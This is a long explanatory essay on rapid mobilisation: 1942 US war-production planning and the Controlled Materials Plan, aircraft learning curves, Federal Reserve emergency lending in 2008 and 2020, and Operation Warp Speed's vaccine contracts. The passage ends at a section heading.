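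Kuznets then examined materials, machine tools and labour separately. The Hoover Institution's *Jim Lacey. Keep From All Thoughtful Men*, a review of a book about the dispute, summarises his findings. He expected definite shortages of rubber, nickel, TNT and smokeless powder in 1942. Some machine tools were so scarce that supplying the number needed that year would take more than two years. The plans also required more workers than the country could provide.

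Kuznets argued that an impossible target would reduce the number of finished weapons, even if it made everyone try harder. A tank needs a hull, an engine and tracks. If factories have enough steel and labour for 80 complete tanks but start on 120, they may end up with 120 hulls and only 60 engines, enough for 60 tanks, with 60 hulls left unused. With an ambitious but attainable goal, they could have made 80 tanks.

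The economists' full report reached the military in September 1942. General Brehon Somervell, who ran Army supply, called the data unreliable and said the differences between Kuznets's estimates were too small to justify changing the goals. He wanted the report hidden from "the eyes of thoughtful men". HistoryNet reports that the two sides argued for two weeks before the military accepted that its goals should not be far above the most industry could probably produce. The economists' schedule implied that an invasion of western Europe would have to wait until 1944. *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II* (2001) treats the dispute as key to deciding how large those forces became.

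The economists who doubted Roosevelt's aircraft targets were mostly right. Factories delivered about 48,000 aircraft in 1942, 20 per cent below that year's target, and about 86,000 in 1943, 31 per cent below that year's target, before reaching 96,000 in 1944. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023) notes that Nathan and Kuznets had earlier doubted that the country could reach even 50,000 a year. They were right about the next eighteen months, but too pessimistic about what the country could do with a few years to build plants and learn.

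### The Controlled Materials Plan

The dispute also cleared the way for a different rationing system, the Controlled Materials Plan, which the Board announced on 2 November 1942. It allocated quantities of steel, copper and aluminium instead of ranking orders by priority.

Each "claimant agency", such as the War Department or the Maritime Commission, told the Board how much of each metal its programmes needed. The Board compared the total with the expected supply and gave each agency an allotment. The agency then had to cut its programmes to fit and divide the metal among its main contractors. Each allotment came with a number that worked like a ration coupon. Contractors passed the numbers on to subcontractors with their orders, and mills honoured them. Anyone who cheated could face a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. Firms that sold standard products to many customers applied to the Board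 directly.

The plan began with seven claimant agencies and had fourteen by August 1943, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1943). Figures that Landon-Lane and Rockoff took from the Board's records show how far the plan cut the agencies' requests in the last quarter of 1943.

| Material | Expected supply | Agencies requested | Board allotted | Agencies passed to main contractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
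| Carbon steel (million short tons) | 15.4 | 19.6 | 16.7 | 15.9 |
| Alloy steel (million short tons) | 2.4 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Copper (million pounds) | 345 | 450 | 364 | 331 |
| Aluminium (million pounds) | 782 | 803 | 728 | 686 |

Historians long credited the plan with rescuing American war production, because output nearly doubled between 1942 and 1943. Landon-Lane and Rockoff think this is a mistake caused by using annual figures. The plan started on a trial basis in April 1943 and became compulsory in July. By then, munitions output had reached 86 per cent of its wartime peak on the Board's monthly index. In their statistical tests, growth accelerated in January 1942 for most kinds of weapon and slowed around the end of 1943, with no general acceleration when the plan was introduced.

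The last column of the table supports them too. Agencies passed on less metal than the Board had given them, and for copper and aluminium they passed on less than the expected supply, which suggests they were not desperate for metal. Nathan had predicted in October 1942 that the plan would come too late to have much influence on 1943. In November he told his committee that a lack of materials was not holding up munitions at that point. He thought the bigger problem was scheduling, since some plants were far behind and others were producing parts long before anyone could use them.

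This makes it hard to believe that the plan caused the rise in output, but it is weaker evidence against rationing in general. The military had already accepted lower goals in the autumn of 1942, which should have reduced the demand for metal months before any mill received an allotment number. I think agreeing on a feasible total did more than the allotments, though nobody can separate their effects with the available data.

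Landon-Lane and Rockoff compare the mobilisation to a gold rush, in which high prices and generous financing drew in firms and workers. After-tax corporate profits rose about 40 per cent between 1939 and 1942. The comparison explains why companies wanted war contracts, but it leaves out a good deal of compulsion, such as the order from Nelson that stopped car production.

### Aircraft and the learning curve

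Aircraft makers had to expand faster than almost any other manufacturers. Airframe companies employed 59,000 people in 1940 and 939,000 in 1943, when engine makers employed another 339,000. Women eventually made up about 40 per cent of the industry's workers. Few of the industry's new workers had ever built a plane, so managers broke skilled jobs into simple steps and redesigned the tools.

Even so, money and urgency could only partly shorten the time from design to mass production. Most wartime aircraft models took two to three years from the start of design to the fifth aircraft, and over a year more to reach the five-hundredth. Nearly all the mass-produced models had entered design before June 1940. Ford's huge Willow Run plant produced almost nothing for its first two years. Ford had to turn 7,500 drawings of the B-24 bomber into more than 20,000, because aircraft makers had relied on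 experienced workers to know what the drawings left out.

Once production started, each plane took less work than the one before. Engineers describe this with a learning curve:

h(n) = h(1) × n^(−b)

Here h(n) is the number of labour hours for the nth aircraft, h(1) is the number for the first, and b measures how quickly the hours fall as output accumulates. Every time total output doubles, the hours per aircraft fall by the same percentage. A common figure for airframes is 20 per cent, which corresponds to b = 0.322. If the first plane takes 100,000 hours, the second takes 80,000, the fourth 64,000, the hundredth about 22,700 and the thousandth about 10,800. Most of the saving comes early, which is one reason a late start is so damaging.

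Boeing needed over 140,000 hours to assemble a B-17 bomber in 1941 and fewer than 20,000 in 1944, a sevenfold improvement. If hours fell by 20 per cent with each doubling of total output, this improvement would require total output to grow about 420 times. Boeing also adopted better tools, new factory layouts and more outside suppliers over the same period, so this calculation does not show that repetition alone produced the gain.

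Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because the government gave more orders to plants it expected to perform well. Fast improvement may therefore have led to high output, as well as the reverse. Ilzetzki deals with this by using changes in military strategy. When the services wanted more bombers and fewer fighters, the reason was the war, not events at one factory. The study therefore predicts demand for each production line from the output of similar aircraft at all other plants.

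On this measure, a 1 per cent increase in demand raised an average plant's total factor productivity, its output for a given combination of labour and capital, by about a third of a per cent. The response over the following year was 60 to 100 per cent larger in plants that had begun the war with little spare capacity. Ilzetzki calls this "learning by necessity". Busy plants moved about 10 per cent of their production hours to outside suppliers within six months of a rise in demand, while plants with spare capacity did not. Some evidence also suggests that busy plants with high demand were more likely to adopt assembly-line methods.

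### How productivity could rise in aircraft plants and fall in manufacturing

Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, appears to reach the opposite conclusion. Total factor productivity across manufacturing fell by 3.7 per cent a year between 1941 and 1944, or about 11 per cent over the three years. Field attributes the decline to the sudden change in what factories made, the hoarding and other bad habits that come with shortages, and the loss of supplies to German and Japanese action.

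The two findings are compatible because war plants can improve quickly and still be less efficient than civilian ones, so moving workers into them can lower average productivity. Kuznets estimated that in the first half of 1943 war industries were about 75 per cent as efficient as comparable civilian industries had been in 1939. For example, if civilian plants have a productivity of 100 and war plants start at 50 with 20 per cent of the workers, the average is 90. If the war plants then improve to 75 but employ 60 per cent of the workers, the average falls to 85, even though no plant has become less productive.

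The studies also measure different things. Ilzetzki's method measures how plants responded to additional orders, but little of the harm from disrupting everyone else. The factory records cover standard aircraft before the military customised them, so they leave out the work of the centres that made these changes. Those centres used between a quarter and a half of all the labour that went into military aircraft, often very inefficiently. In one case, workers spent 8,000 hours modifying a plane that had taken 9,000 hours to build.

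The wartime record suggests that demand can push a hard-pressed plant to find better methods, but that a country that moves millions of people into unfamiliar work should expect to lose efficiency for several years. The United States could absorb the loss because it had so many factories and, in 1940, so many unemployed workers.

### Waste, deaths and closed firms

Some of the waste came from moving quickly. The Planning Committee heard in November 1942 that 73 per cent of the steel going into 22 types of aircraft engine became scrap, although its members were unsure what a normal figure would be. The War Department also ordered plants that nobody needed. Some locomotive works switched to making tanks when the Allies were shorter of locomotives than of tanks.

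Accidents at work killed roughly 18,000 Americans a year across all industries in 1942 and 1943. The toll was already about 17,000 in 1940, so conversion accounts for only part of it, and the workforce had grown since then. But new workers were putting in long shifts on unfamiliar machines, and output figures don't measure the risks they took.

Small manufacturers lost out as well. About a hundred large companies received most of the contracts, and in early 1942 Nelson stopped production of more than 400 civilian products that used iron or steel. Many small firms could get neither war work nor metal, and went bankrupt. Nelson said he did not have the staff to deal with 184,000 manufacturers individually. In July 1942 the Planning Committee advised helping small firms to find war work or to close in an orderly way, but opposed loans or grants for those that could do neither. It saw no essential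 difference between a businessman who had to give up his firm and a doctor whom the Army called into service. But unlike the doctor, who could usually return to his practice after the war, a businessman who had sold his machinery for scrap had no firm to return to.

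## How central banks responded in 2008 and 2020

A central bank can lend billions of dollars on the day it decides to, because it creates money by changing a number in an account. It doesn't need new equipment first, as car plants did before they could make aircraft engines. The law, doubt about which borrowers it should help, and the practical work of lending to firms it has never dealt with can all slow it down. The Federal Reserve struggled with all of these between 2007 and 2009, and in March 2020 it reused much of what it had worked out.

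### Runs and Bagehot's rule

Banks and investment firms borrow for short periods to hold assets that pay out over years. In a run, the short-term lenders stop renewing their loans because each fears that the others will get out first. The firm then has to sell assets quickly at poor prices, and its losses frighten the remaining lenders, which can ruin a firm that would have survived if its lenders had waited.

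Some of the worst runs of 2008 happened in the market for repurchase agreements, or repos. In a repo, a firm sells securities for cash and promises to buy them back, often the next day. This is in effect a loan with the securities as collateral. The lender might advance $95 against bonds worth $100, to protect itself if the borrower fails. Ball (2016), in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers*, reports that investment banks therefore thought repo lenders would keep lending even in a crisis. But the lenders abruptly stopped lending to Bear Stearns in March 2008 and to Lehman Brothers in September, for reasons Ball considers not entirely clear even now. Lehman had owed more than $200 billion in repos early that year.

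A lender of last resort is a central bank that lends to solvent borrowers when private lenders will not. The standard guide for such lending is a rule from Walter Bagehot, a nineteenth-century British journalist. *The Federal Reserve's Response to COVID-19* (Labonte, 2021) quotes a modern version, under which a central bank facing a panic should lend quickly and without a fixed limit, but only to solvent firms with good collateral and at a high rate. A fixed limit would give people a reason to rush for the money. The collateral protects the central bank from losses, and the high rate sends borrowers back to private lenders once the panic ends.

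The hard part of applying the rule is judging whether a firm is solvent. Suppose a firm has assets worth $100 billion and debts of $90 billion, and must repay $40 billion tomorrow with only $5 billion in cash. It is solvent but illiquid, and a loan can save it. If the assets are worth only $80 billion, the firm is insolvent, and the same loan lets the first creditors to withdraw be repaid in full while increasing the losses of the others. In a panic, few people are buying assets, so nobody can be sure what the firm's assets are worth or whether it is solvent.

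### Section 13(3) before and after 2010

The Fed normally lends only to banks, through its discount window. Congress added Section 13(3) to the Federal Reserve Act in 1932 so the Fed could also lend to other businesses in an emergency. The Fed made 123 such loans by 1936, totaling $1.5 million, and then lent nothing to nonbanks under the clause until 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve*.

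A small amendment in 1991 made the Fed's old emergency lending power much more useful by removing the requirement that borrowers offer the same kinds of collateral that banks brought to the discount window. Investment banks mostly did not own such collateral. Senator Christopher Dodd, who sponsored the change, wanted the Fed to be able to lend to securities firms in another stock market crash like the one in 1987.

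After the Fed used the clause to rescue individual companies, Congress rewrote it in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The Fed added detail in a 2015 rule.

| | In 2008 | Since Dodd-Frank and the 2015 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Circumstances | "Unusual and exigent" | The same |
| Who may borrow | Any individual, partnership or corporation | Participants in a broad programme with at least five eligible borrowers |
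| Purpose | Not stated | Liquidity for the financial system, not aid to a failing company |
| Insolvent borrowers | No explicit ban | Banned |
| Security | Enough to satisfy the lending Reserve Bank | Must also protect taxpayers from losses |
| Approval | Five Fed governors | Five governors and the Treasury Secretary |
| Interest rate | Same legal limits as the discount window | Above the normal market rate |

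In both periods the Fed also needed evidence that borrowers could not get adequate credit elsewhere. Dodd-Frank was meant to stop rescues of single firms while leaving the Fed free to support whole markets. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Fed in 2008, accepted the limit on rescues because the same Act created a procedure for winding down large financial firms.

Section 13(3) allows the Fed to lend but has no provision for buying assets. The Fed got around this in 2008 by setting up companies and lending them money to buy assets, which then served as collateral for the loans. Labonte points out that this is legally a secured loan but economically a purchase, since the Fed cannot really make a secured loan to itself. Dodd-Frank neither approved nor prohibited the arrangement, and the Fed used it again in 2020.

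### August 2007 to Bear Stearns

*Ten Years After Bear* (Cecchetti and Schoenholtz, 2018) dates the start of the crisis to 9 August 2007, when the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that had invested in US subprime mortgages. That day, the European Central Bank (ECB) lent euro-area banks €94.8 billion overnight. The Fed cut the interest rate on discount window loans later in August, but a bank that borrowed there risked looking weak.

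To avoid this stigma, the Fed announced the Term Auction Facility on 12 December, which would auction loans to many banks at once. It held the first auction five days later. At the programme's peak, banks owed $493 billion, according to Weinberg's *Federal Reserve Credit Programs During the Meltdown*.

The Fed also opened swap lines with the ECB and the Swiss National Bank on 12 December. European banks had bought dollar assets with short-term dollar loans, and the ECB cannot create dollars. In a swap, the ECB might hand over €8 billion for $10 billion and agree to reverse the trade later at the same exchange rate. It lends the dollars to its own banks and takes the loss if one of them fails to repay. The Fed therefore doesn't have to judge the health of banks it does not supervise, and the fixed rate protects it if the euro falls.

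Bear Stearns, an investment bank, ran short of cash in March 2008. The Fed had announced on 11 March that it would lend Treasury securities to dealers in exchange for assets that were harder to sell, but the first auction was not until 27 March, too late for Bear. On 14 March the Fed lent Bear money through JPMorgan Chase, and on Sunday 16 March it committed $30 billion so that JPMorgan would take the firm over. The same evening it announced the Primary Dealer Credit Facility, which opened the next day and offered overnight loans to all the securities firms that trade directly with the Fed. The Fed had made the decision on Bear over a weekend, but the purchase of the firm's troubled assets did not close until 26 June, according to GAO's timeline of the crisis.

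### Lehman, AIG and the argument over the law

Lehman Brothers lost its funding in the week of 8 September 2008. Officials spent the weekend looking for a buyer. Barclays nearly agreed to a deal, but British regulators would not approve it without a shareholder vote, which would have taken at least a month. Lehman filed for bankruptcy early on Monday 15 September. The next day the Fed agreed to lend up to $85 billion to American International Group (AIG), a giant insurer.

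Bernanke has said many times that the Fed wanted to save Lehman but legally could not, because Lehman did not have enough collateral. Ball disputes this in a monograph of over 200 pages. At realistic prices, Lehman had about $570 billion in assets and roughly the same in liabilities, but $115 billion of the liabilities was long-term unsecured debt not due for at least a year. If every other creditor had demanded cash at once, Lehman would have needed $455 billion, and it could have offered all $570 billion of its assets as collateral. Ball thinks Lehman actually needed far less, about $88 billion for some weeks or months, and that it had at least $131 billion of assets that the Fed's existing facility for dealers would have accepted.

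*The Lender of Last Resort and the Lehman Bankruptcy*, a reply on the economics blog Money and Banking, calls these valuations very hopeful. Lehman had shown its books to potential investors around the world and found none willing to put in money. The reply cites a 2013 estimate that Lehman's debts exceeded its assets by $100–200 billion. At the low end of that range, Lehman's assets would still just have covered Ball's worst case, but at the high end they would have fallen about $85 billion short.

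The reply's stronger objection does not depend on the exact figure. If a central bank lends to firms that are probably insolvent, any firm that borrows from it will look insolvent, and healthy firms will stop borrowing. But this is an argument that the loan would have been unwise, not that it would have been illegal, because the statute in 2008 did not require a borrower to be solvent.

Ball's evidence about officials' reasoning is harder to answer. He found no sign in the record that they had examined whether Lehman's collateral was adequate, or that legal limits had held them back. In his first public explanation, on 23 September, Bernanke said that investors had had time to prepare for Lehman's failure, and he did not mention inadequate collateral until 7 October. The Fed also refused to let Lehman's London business borrow from the facility for dealers, but a week later gave that access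 to the London businesses of Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch. Its loan to AIG was backed by the company's general assets rather than by specific securities.

The legal explanation therefore looks weak, but a rescue would not necessarily have ended the crisis. By one New York University measure, US financial firms were short of more than $900 billion of capital by the end of July, and Lehman was not among the ten largest contributors. Ball thinks that political considerations mattered, that officials underestimated the damage Lehman's failure would cause, and that Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson effectively made a decision that legally belonged to the Fed. The Fed had standing emergency authority and did not need to ask Congress for permission, but officials still had to be willing to use it.

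### The rescue bill and the autumn programmes

Loans could not repair firms that had lost too much money, so on 20 September Paulson asked Congress for $700 billion to buy troubled assets. The House rejected the bill on 29 September by 228 votes to 205. Share prices collapsed, and on 3 October the House passed a revised version by 263 to 171. Money and Banking attributes the second vote to that collapse. Two weeks is very fast for a law of that size, but Lehman's failure had not been enough to pass the bill, even though almost everyone involved accepted that the failure was an emergency.

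The Fed could act without those votes. Lehman's bankruptcy had caused losses at a money market fund, a kind of fund that investors treat almost like a bank account, and investors began pulling money out of similar funds. On 19 September the Fed offered banks loans to buy the assets these funds were trying to sell. The funds had also stopped buying commercial paper, the short-term debt that companies use to pay wages and suppliers, so the Fed announced on 7 October that it would buy this debt itself. It started on 27 October and eventually held about $350 billion of it.

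Some of the Fed's response in 2008 was trial and error. On 3 October it authorised direct loans to money market funds, then withdrew the authorisation a week later, according to GAO's audit. On 21 October it announced another facility for the same funds, which nobody used. On 25 November it announced the Term Asset-Backed Securities Loan Facility (TALF) to support bonds backed by car loans, student loans and similar debt. TALF opened in March 2009. The Treasury envisioned a $1 trillion programme, but TALF's loans peaked at $48 billion.

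The Fed also expanded its swap lines quickly. It added the central banks of Japan, Britain and Canada on 18 September, and by the end of October it had lines with fourteen foreign central banks, including those of Brazil, Mexico, South Korea and Singapore. In early December, these banks owed the Fed $586 billion.

The ECB relied more on its ordinary tools than the Fed did. From 15 October 2008 it lent banks as much as they asked for at a fixed rate, against collateral. Euro-area companies borrow mostly from banks rather than from bond markets, and the ECB was already lending to a large number of banks, so it had less need for a power like the Fed's Section 13(3).

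### March 2020

In 2008, the Fed introduced its four main market facilities over eight months. When the pandemic reached the United States, it announced the same four in six days. The table includes the Fed's other main measures up to 9 April.

| Date in 2020 | What the Fed announced | Earlier version |
|---|---|---|
| 15 March | Interest rates near zero; at least $700 billion of bond purchases; easier discount window loans; cheaper dollar swaps with five central banks | Bond purchases and swap lines from 2007–09 |
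| 17 March | Loans to securities dealers; purchases of commercial paper | March and October 2008 |
| 18 March | Loans to support money market funds | September 2008 |
| 19 March | Swap lines with nine more central banks | The same nine in 2008 |
| 23 March | TALF; two corporate bond facilities; bond purchases without a fixed limit | TALF from November 2008; corporate facilities new |
| 6–9 April | Funding for small-business lenders; Main Street loans; purchases of state and city debt | None |

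The bond purchases on 15 and 23 March were quantitative easing, in which a central bank buys government and mortgage bonds in large amounts to push down long-term interest rates. They also gave investors who urgently needed cash a buyer. The Fed did not need Section 13(3) for them, since buying such bonds is part of its ordinary business. Its balance sheet grew from $4.7 trillion on 19 March to $7 trillion on 20 May.

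In *The Fed's Emergency Lending Evolves* (Sablik, 2020), New York University economist Kim Schoenholtz says the Fed needed years to develop its emergency lending tools in the 2008 crisis and revived them almost instantly in 2020. That is true of the announcements, but dates from GAO and the New York Fed (2021), which ran most of the facilities, show that the gap between announcing a facility and opening it barely changed.

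| Facility | Announced and opened, 2008–09 | Days | Announced and opened, 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securities dealers | 16 March, 17 March | 1 | 17 March, 20 March | 3 |
| Money market funds | 19 September, 22 September | 3 | 18 March, 23 March | 5 |
| Commercial paper | 7 October, 27 October | 20 | 17 March, 14 April | 28 |
| TALF | 25 November, 3 March | 98 | 23 March, 17 June | 86 |

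Three of the four emergency lending facilities that the Federal Reserve revived from 2008 took slightly longer to open after being announced in 2020 than they had the first time. Reusing the 2008 designs mostly saved time before the announcement, when officials would otherwise have been arguing about what to build and whether it was legal.

The type of borrower seems to explain the later delay better than familiarity does. In 2020 three programmes lent directly, mainly to banks and dealers that the Fed already knew, and all opened within a week. The other six bought assets or made loans through specially created companies, and took at least four weeks. This accounts for both exceptions to the familiarity explanation. TALF was an old design but needed a new company and new contracts. The facility for small-business lenders was new but mostly lent to banks against government-guaranteed loans.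 With only nine programmes, this evidence is suggestive at best, and the Fed may have put the most urgent ones first.

The money market facility made 568 loans in its first week to meet withdrawals from 102 funds, and it made no new loans after 23 April. The Fed needed to lend far less in 2020 than in 2008, when loans under Section 13(3) peaked at $710 billion. Labonte gives a peak of $197 billion for April 2020. That looks too high, because the separate peaks of the three facilities then open add up to only about $91 billion.

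The Fed, the ECB and the central banks of Britain, Canada, Japan and Switzerland could act quickly on 15 March 2020 because they had made their swap lines permanent in 2013 and only had to change the terms. Borrowing under all the swap lines reached nearly $450 billion in May.

### Where a promise was enough

The Fed's announcement on 23 March 2020 that it would buy corporate bonds could lower their yields weeks before it bought any, as a simplified example shows. An investor owns a bond that will pay $100 in a year, and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of having to sell it early. In a frozen market, an early sale would bring only $80. Ignoring interest, the bond is worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 80 = $94 to them. If the Fed promises to buy such bonds at $95, the value rises to 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 95 = $98.50. Other investors make the same calculation and start buying again, so few people need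 to sell to the Fed.

In 2020, the Fed's two corporate credit facilities could have bought $750 billion of debt between them, but their holdings peaked at about $14 billion, while companies sold a record amount of bonds to private investors. The promise to buy corporate debt was believable because the Fed can create as much money as it needs and the Treasury had agreed to cover the first losses.

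The effect of announcements was even clearer at the ECB, whose statements moved bond prices in both directions within a week. On 12 March 2020 it announced more bond purchases and cheap loans to banks. But its president, Christine Lagarde, told reporters that the ECB was not there to close spreads, meaning the gaps between what different euro-area governments pay to borrow. Italian yields jumped. On the evening of 18 March, after an unscheduled meeting, the ECB announced a €750 billion Pandemic Emergency Purchase Programme, which it could direct towards the countries under most pressure. Italian yields fell sharply the next morning, a week before the purchases began on 26 March. In 2012 the ECB had calmed the same markets by announcing a different bond-buying scheme, which it has never used.

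### Why the Main Street programme was slow

Medium-sized companies usually borrow from banks, and their loans do not trade on a public market. A promise from the Fed could not lower their borrowing costs by influencing investors, so someone had to lend them the money. The Main Street Lending Program was supposed to do this by having banks make five-year loans to businesses and sell most of each loan to the Fed. Banks would keep a share so that they had a reason to check the borrower. Companies could defer interest payments for one year and principal payments for two.

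The Fed announced the Main Street Lending Program on 9 April 2020 and opened it 88 days later, on 6 July. Officials changed the terms repeatedly. They first limited it to firms with up to 10,000 workers or $2.5 billion in revenue, then raised the limits to 15,000 workers and $5 billion. By the time it closed in January 2021, the programme had supported about 1,800 loans worth $16.5 billion, less than 3 per cent of its $600 billion capacity. The Fed's facility for states and cities bought only four bonds, from the state of Illinois and New York's transit authority.

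Labonte gives two possible reasons for the low use of the newer programmes. Private credit recovered soon after the announcements, and the Fed's terms were less attractive than those on private loans. The recovery explains well why the corporate facility went unused, but it is a less convincing explanation for Main Street, because lending there was still growing when the programme ended and banks in general had tightened their standards for business loans.

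Bagehot's rule was part of the problem. A lender that follows it must avoid expected losses and charge more than the normal market rate, so it is little help to a restaurant chain that has lost half its customers. Such a company may need a grant, but the Fed's chair, Jerome Powell, said in May 2020 that the Fed has "lending powers, not spending powers". As the pandemic went on, more companies went from being short of cash to being insolvent.

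These programmes also stretched the 2010 law. Dodd-Frank requires them to provide liquidity to the financial system, but Lev Menand, a law professor at Columbia, argued that loans to ordinary businesses and cities do not. If they did, he wrote, any loan would qualify and the words Congress added would mean nothing. Congress had approved money for the programmes in the CARES Act, describing their purpose in the same terms, but it did not amend the requirement. In December 2020, Congress barred the Fed from reopening the Main Street, city and corporate bond programmes.

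### Did it work, and what did it cost?

Labonte writes that most economists think the response in 2020 prevented a financial crisis and a much deeper recession. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Federal Reserve Liquidity Programs*, Narayana Kocherlakota, then the bank's president, said the 2008 programmes kept illiquid but solvent firms alive. But Kocherlakota was judging his own institution's work, and nobody can observe how either crisis would have unfolded without the loans.

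The influenza pandemic of 1918 offers a better comparison, because only some US banks could then borrow from the Fed as a lender of last resort. Sablik describes research by economists at three US financial agencies, who found that banks with access maintained or increased their lending during the outbreak, while banks without it cut back. Both groups faced the same shock, though they may have differed in ways other than access to the Fed.

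The Fed lost nothing on its 2008 emergency loans and made more than $30 billion. This profit, which the Fed's defenders often mention, doesn't show that the loans were safe when the Fed made them. Some of the collateral would have been worth much less if the economy had done worse. Bernanke (2012), in *Some reflections on the crisis and the policy response*, argued that even the loans for Bear Stearns and AIG had followed Bagehot's approach. *Ben Bernanke and Bagehot's Rules*, published by the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, rejects the claim.

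Another drawback is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear part of the loss. Alex Wolman of the Richmond Fed told Sablik that a reliable backstop can stop a panic early, but may also distort prices and encourage too much borrowing in the long run. The corporate bond programme is a likely example. More than half of the bonds it held at the end of 2020 had the lowest investment-grade rating, and about 3 per cent were junk, so part of its help went to companies that had already borrowed heavily. Lending programmes that end without losses may increase moral hazard, because they make the next rescue look cheap. The effect is very hard to measure, since it depends on risks that people take years later because they expect help.

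The benefits were also uneven. The quickest tools worked through financial markets, so they first helped those who already had access to those markets, including people who owned shares and bonds. US share prices had passed their pre-pandemic level by August 2020, when millions of people were still out of work, and lending to households with poor credit fell. The gains in share and bond prices probably protected some jobs too, because a large employer that cannot refinance its debt will cut staff.

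Inflation later became the main criticism of the 2020 response. US consumer prices rose 9.1 per cent in the year to June 2022, and euro-area inflation reached 10.6 per cent that October. Critics blame central banks for keeping monetary policy too loose for too long. Others put more weight on supply-chain disruptions, government spending and the jump in energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine. The emergency loans could have contributed little, because they were small and most of the programmes had stopped lending by mid-2021. The criticism applies more strongly to the bond purchases and near-zero interest rates. The Fed had promised to keep rates low until the economy reached full employment, and to keep buying bonds until the economy had made "substantial further progress". In early March 2022, two years after the panic that prompted the purchases, annual inflation was close to 8 per cent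 and the Fed was still adding to its bond holdings.

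## How Operation Warp Speed bought vaccines before they were proven

Unlike the Fed's promise to buy bonds, a promise to buy vaccines helps only if companies build the factories to make them. Companies normally wait until they know a vaccine works, but Operation Warp Speed paid them to start earlier. It backed six Covid-19 vaccines in 2020.

### Who ran it

The Trump administration announced the programme on 15 May 2020 as a joint effort of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the Department of Defense. Its target was 300 million doses of a safe and effective vaccine by January 2021, according to HHS's *Explaining Operation Warp Speed* (2020). Moncef Slaoui, former head of vaccines at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, became chief adviser. General Gustave Perna, head of the Army's supply command, became chief operating officer. HHS had already promised money to Johnson &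 Johnson in March and Moderna in April, so Slaoui and Perna inherited part of their vaccine portfolio.

The programme's board could make decisions without White House clearance. It reported to Jared Kushner, President Trump's son-in-law and senior adviser, who reported to the president, according to *How To Reuse the Operation Warp Speed Model* (2023), from the think tank Institute for Progress. Each vaccine had a product coordination team, with a leader and specialists from industry and government. Every federal agency except the FDA had to tell the team leader before contacting the manufacturer. A company with equipment stuck at customs could therefore take the problem to one team, which could solve it without convening several agencies. The programme also stationed officers in factories to report problems as they arose.

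*Rules for Operating at Warp Speed*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that this arrangement left out the body Congress had set up to coordinate responses to biological threats. It also cites a senior defence official who said decisions were quick partly because an industry executive and a logistician were in charge, rather than health experts who worked by consensus.

### Building factories during the trials

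Vaccine developers usually work in sequence. They test a candidate in animals, then in a small group of people, then in hundreds and finally in thousands, and they build most of their manufacturing capacity near the end. Two companies told auditors for GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) that developers do this because each stage is expensive, especially the later ones, and the results of each show whether the next is worth paying for.

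Under Warp Speed, companies started large-scale manufacturing while trials were still running. They also overlapped or combined some trial phases, though all of them collected safety data from a small number of people before starting large trials. Meanwhile, the government ordered vials and syringes and planned deliveries. HHS described this as taking a financial risk but not a product risk. That is right for the early manufacturing, because if a trial fails, the doses already made go to waste and nobody receives them.

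Suppose a vaccine has a 30 per cent chance of working, and its factory costs $500 million and takes three months to build. A company that waits for the trial results spends the money only if the vaccine works. A company that builds at risk, during the trial, has a 30 per cent chance of supplying the vaccine three months sooner and a 70 per cent chance of wasting $500 million, an expected loss of $350 million. Building early is worthwhile if those three months are worth more than about $1.2 billion ($350 million ÷ 0.3).

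For a country in a pandemic, they are worth far more. *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations* (D'Souza, Hoyt and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate of $390 billion for the United States alone. *Expanding capacity for vaccines against Covid-19 and future pandemics* (Athey, Castillo and colleagues, 2022) estimates the worldwide gain at about $3 trillion, assuming the pandemic did $1 trillion of harm a month.

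Manufacturers would have received very little of that benefit. Governments paid between $4 and $60 for a course of vaccine that Athey and colleagues value at about $6,200 to society. A fixed price also gives a company no extra reward for delivering in one month instead of twelve. Waiting can therefore make sense for a company even when it is disastrous for everyone else, which is the main argument for having a government carry the risk.

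### Pfizer's terms and Moderna's

A government can cover a developer's costs as they arise (push funding) or promise to pay for a successful product (pull funding). Pfizer accepted only pull funding. In July 2020 it agreed to supply 100 million doses for $1.95 billion, or $19.50 each. GAO's *COVID-19* (2021) reports that the government owed nothing until the FDA had authorised or licensed the vaccine and Pfizer had delivered doses. If Pfizer had stopped development because of poor trial data, the government could have ended the deal at no cost.

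Moderna received both development funding and an advance order. HHS awarded it $430 million in April 2020 for trials and other development work. In August the Defense Department ordered 100 million doses at $12.25 each, with options on 400 million more at $16.50. The department paid Moderna as the company reached agreed milestones, whether or not the FDA had authorised the vaccine. Moderna would earn an extra $3 a dose if it obtained an emergency use authorisation by 31 January 2021, which it did six weeks before the deadline.

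Moderna's first 100 million doses cost the government almost exactly as much per dose as Pfizer's. Moderna's purchase price was much lower, but the April award and the bonus brought the total to at least $19.55 per dose. The main difference was who would have lost money if the vaccine had failed. Pfizer could afford to take that risk, whereas a small company like Moderna might not have raised enough money in time.

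In return for carrying the risk, the government got more control. It could place officers in Moderna's plants but not in Pfizer's. Moderna and the other four companies also agreed that if they abandoned their vaccine or went bankrupt, another firm could make it for the government. The government could not use this right because of quality problems, a later price rise or simply a need for more doses.

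Pull funding pays companies only if they succeed, which seems safer for taxpayers, but it becomes expensive when the buyer wants to include candidates that are unlikely to work. D'Souza and colleagues give an example with five candidates that each need $1 billion and have chances of success of 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent. The weakest will take part only if success pays at least $10 billion. If every successful company gets the same amount, the expected cost is $10 billion × (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1), or $15 billion. Paying all five companies' costs directly takes $5 billion.

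But a company whose costs are covered may exaggerate them or spend the money on a pet project. In *Preparing for a Pandemic*, Ahuja, Athey and colleagues (2021) therefore advise buyers to fund factories directly and carry most of the risk of failure, while leaving companies some direct incentive to succeed. If the government in the example covers 85 per cent of costs and relies on a reward for success to cover the rest, its expected bill is $6.5 billion.

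### Contracts outside the usual rules

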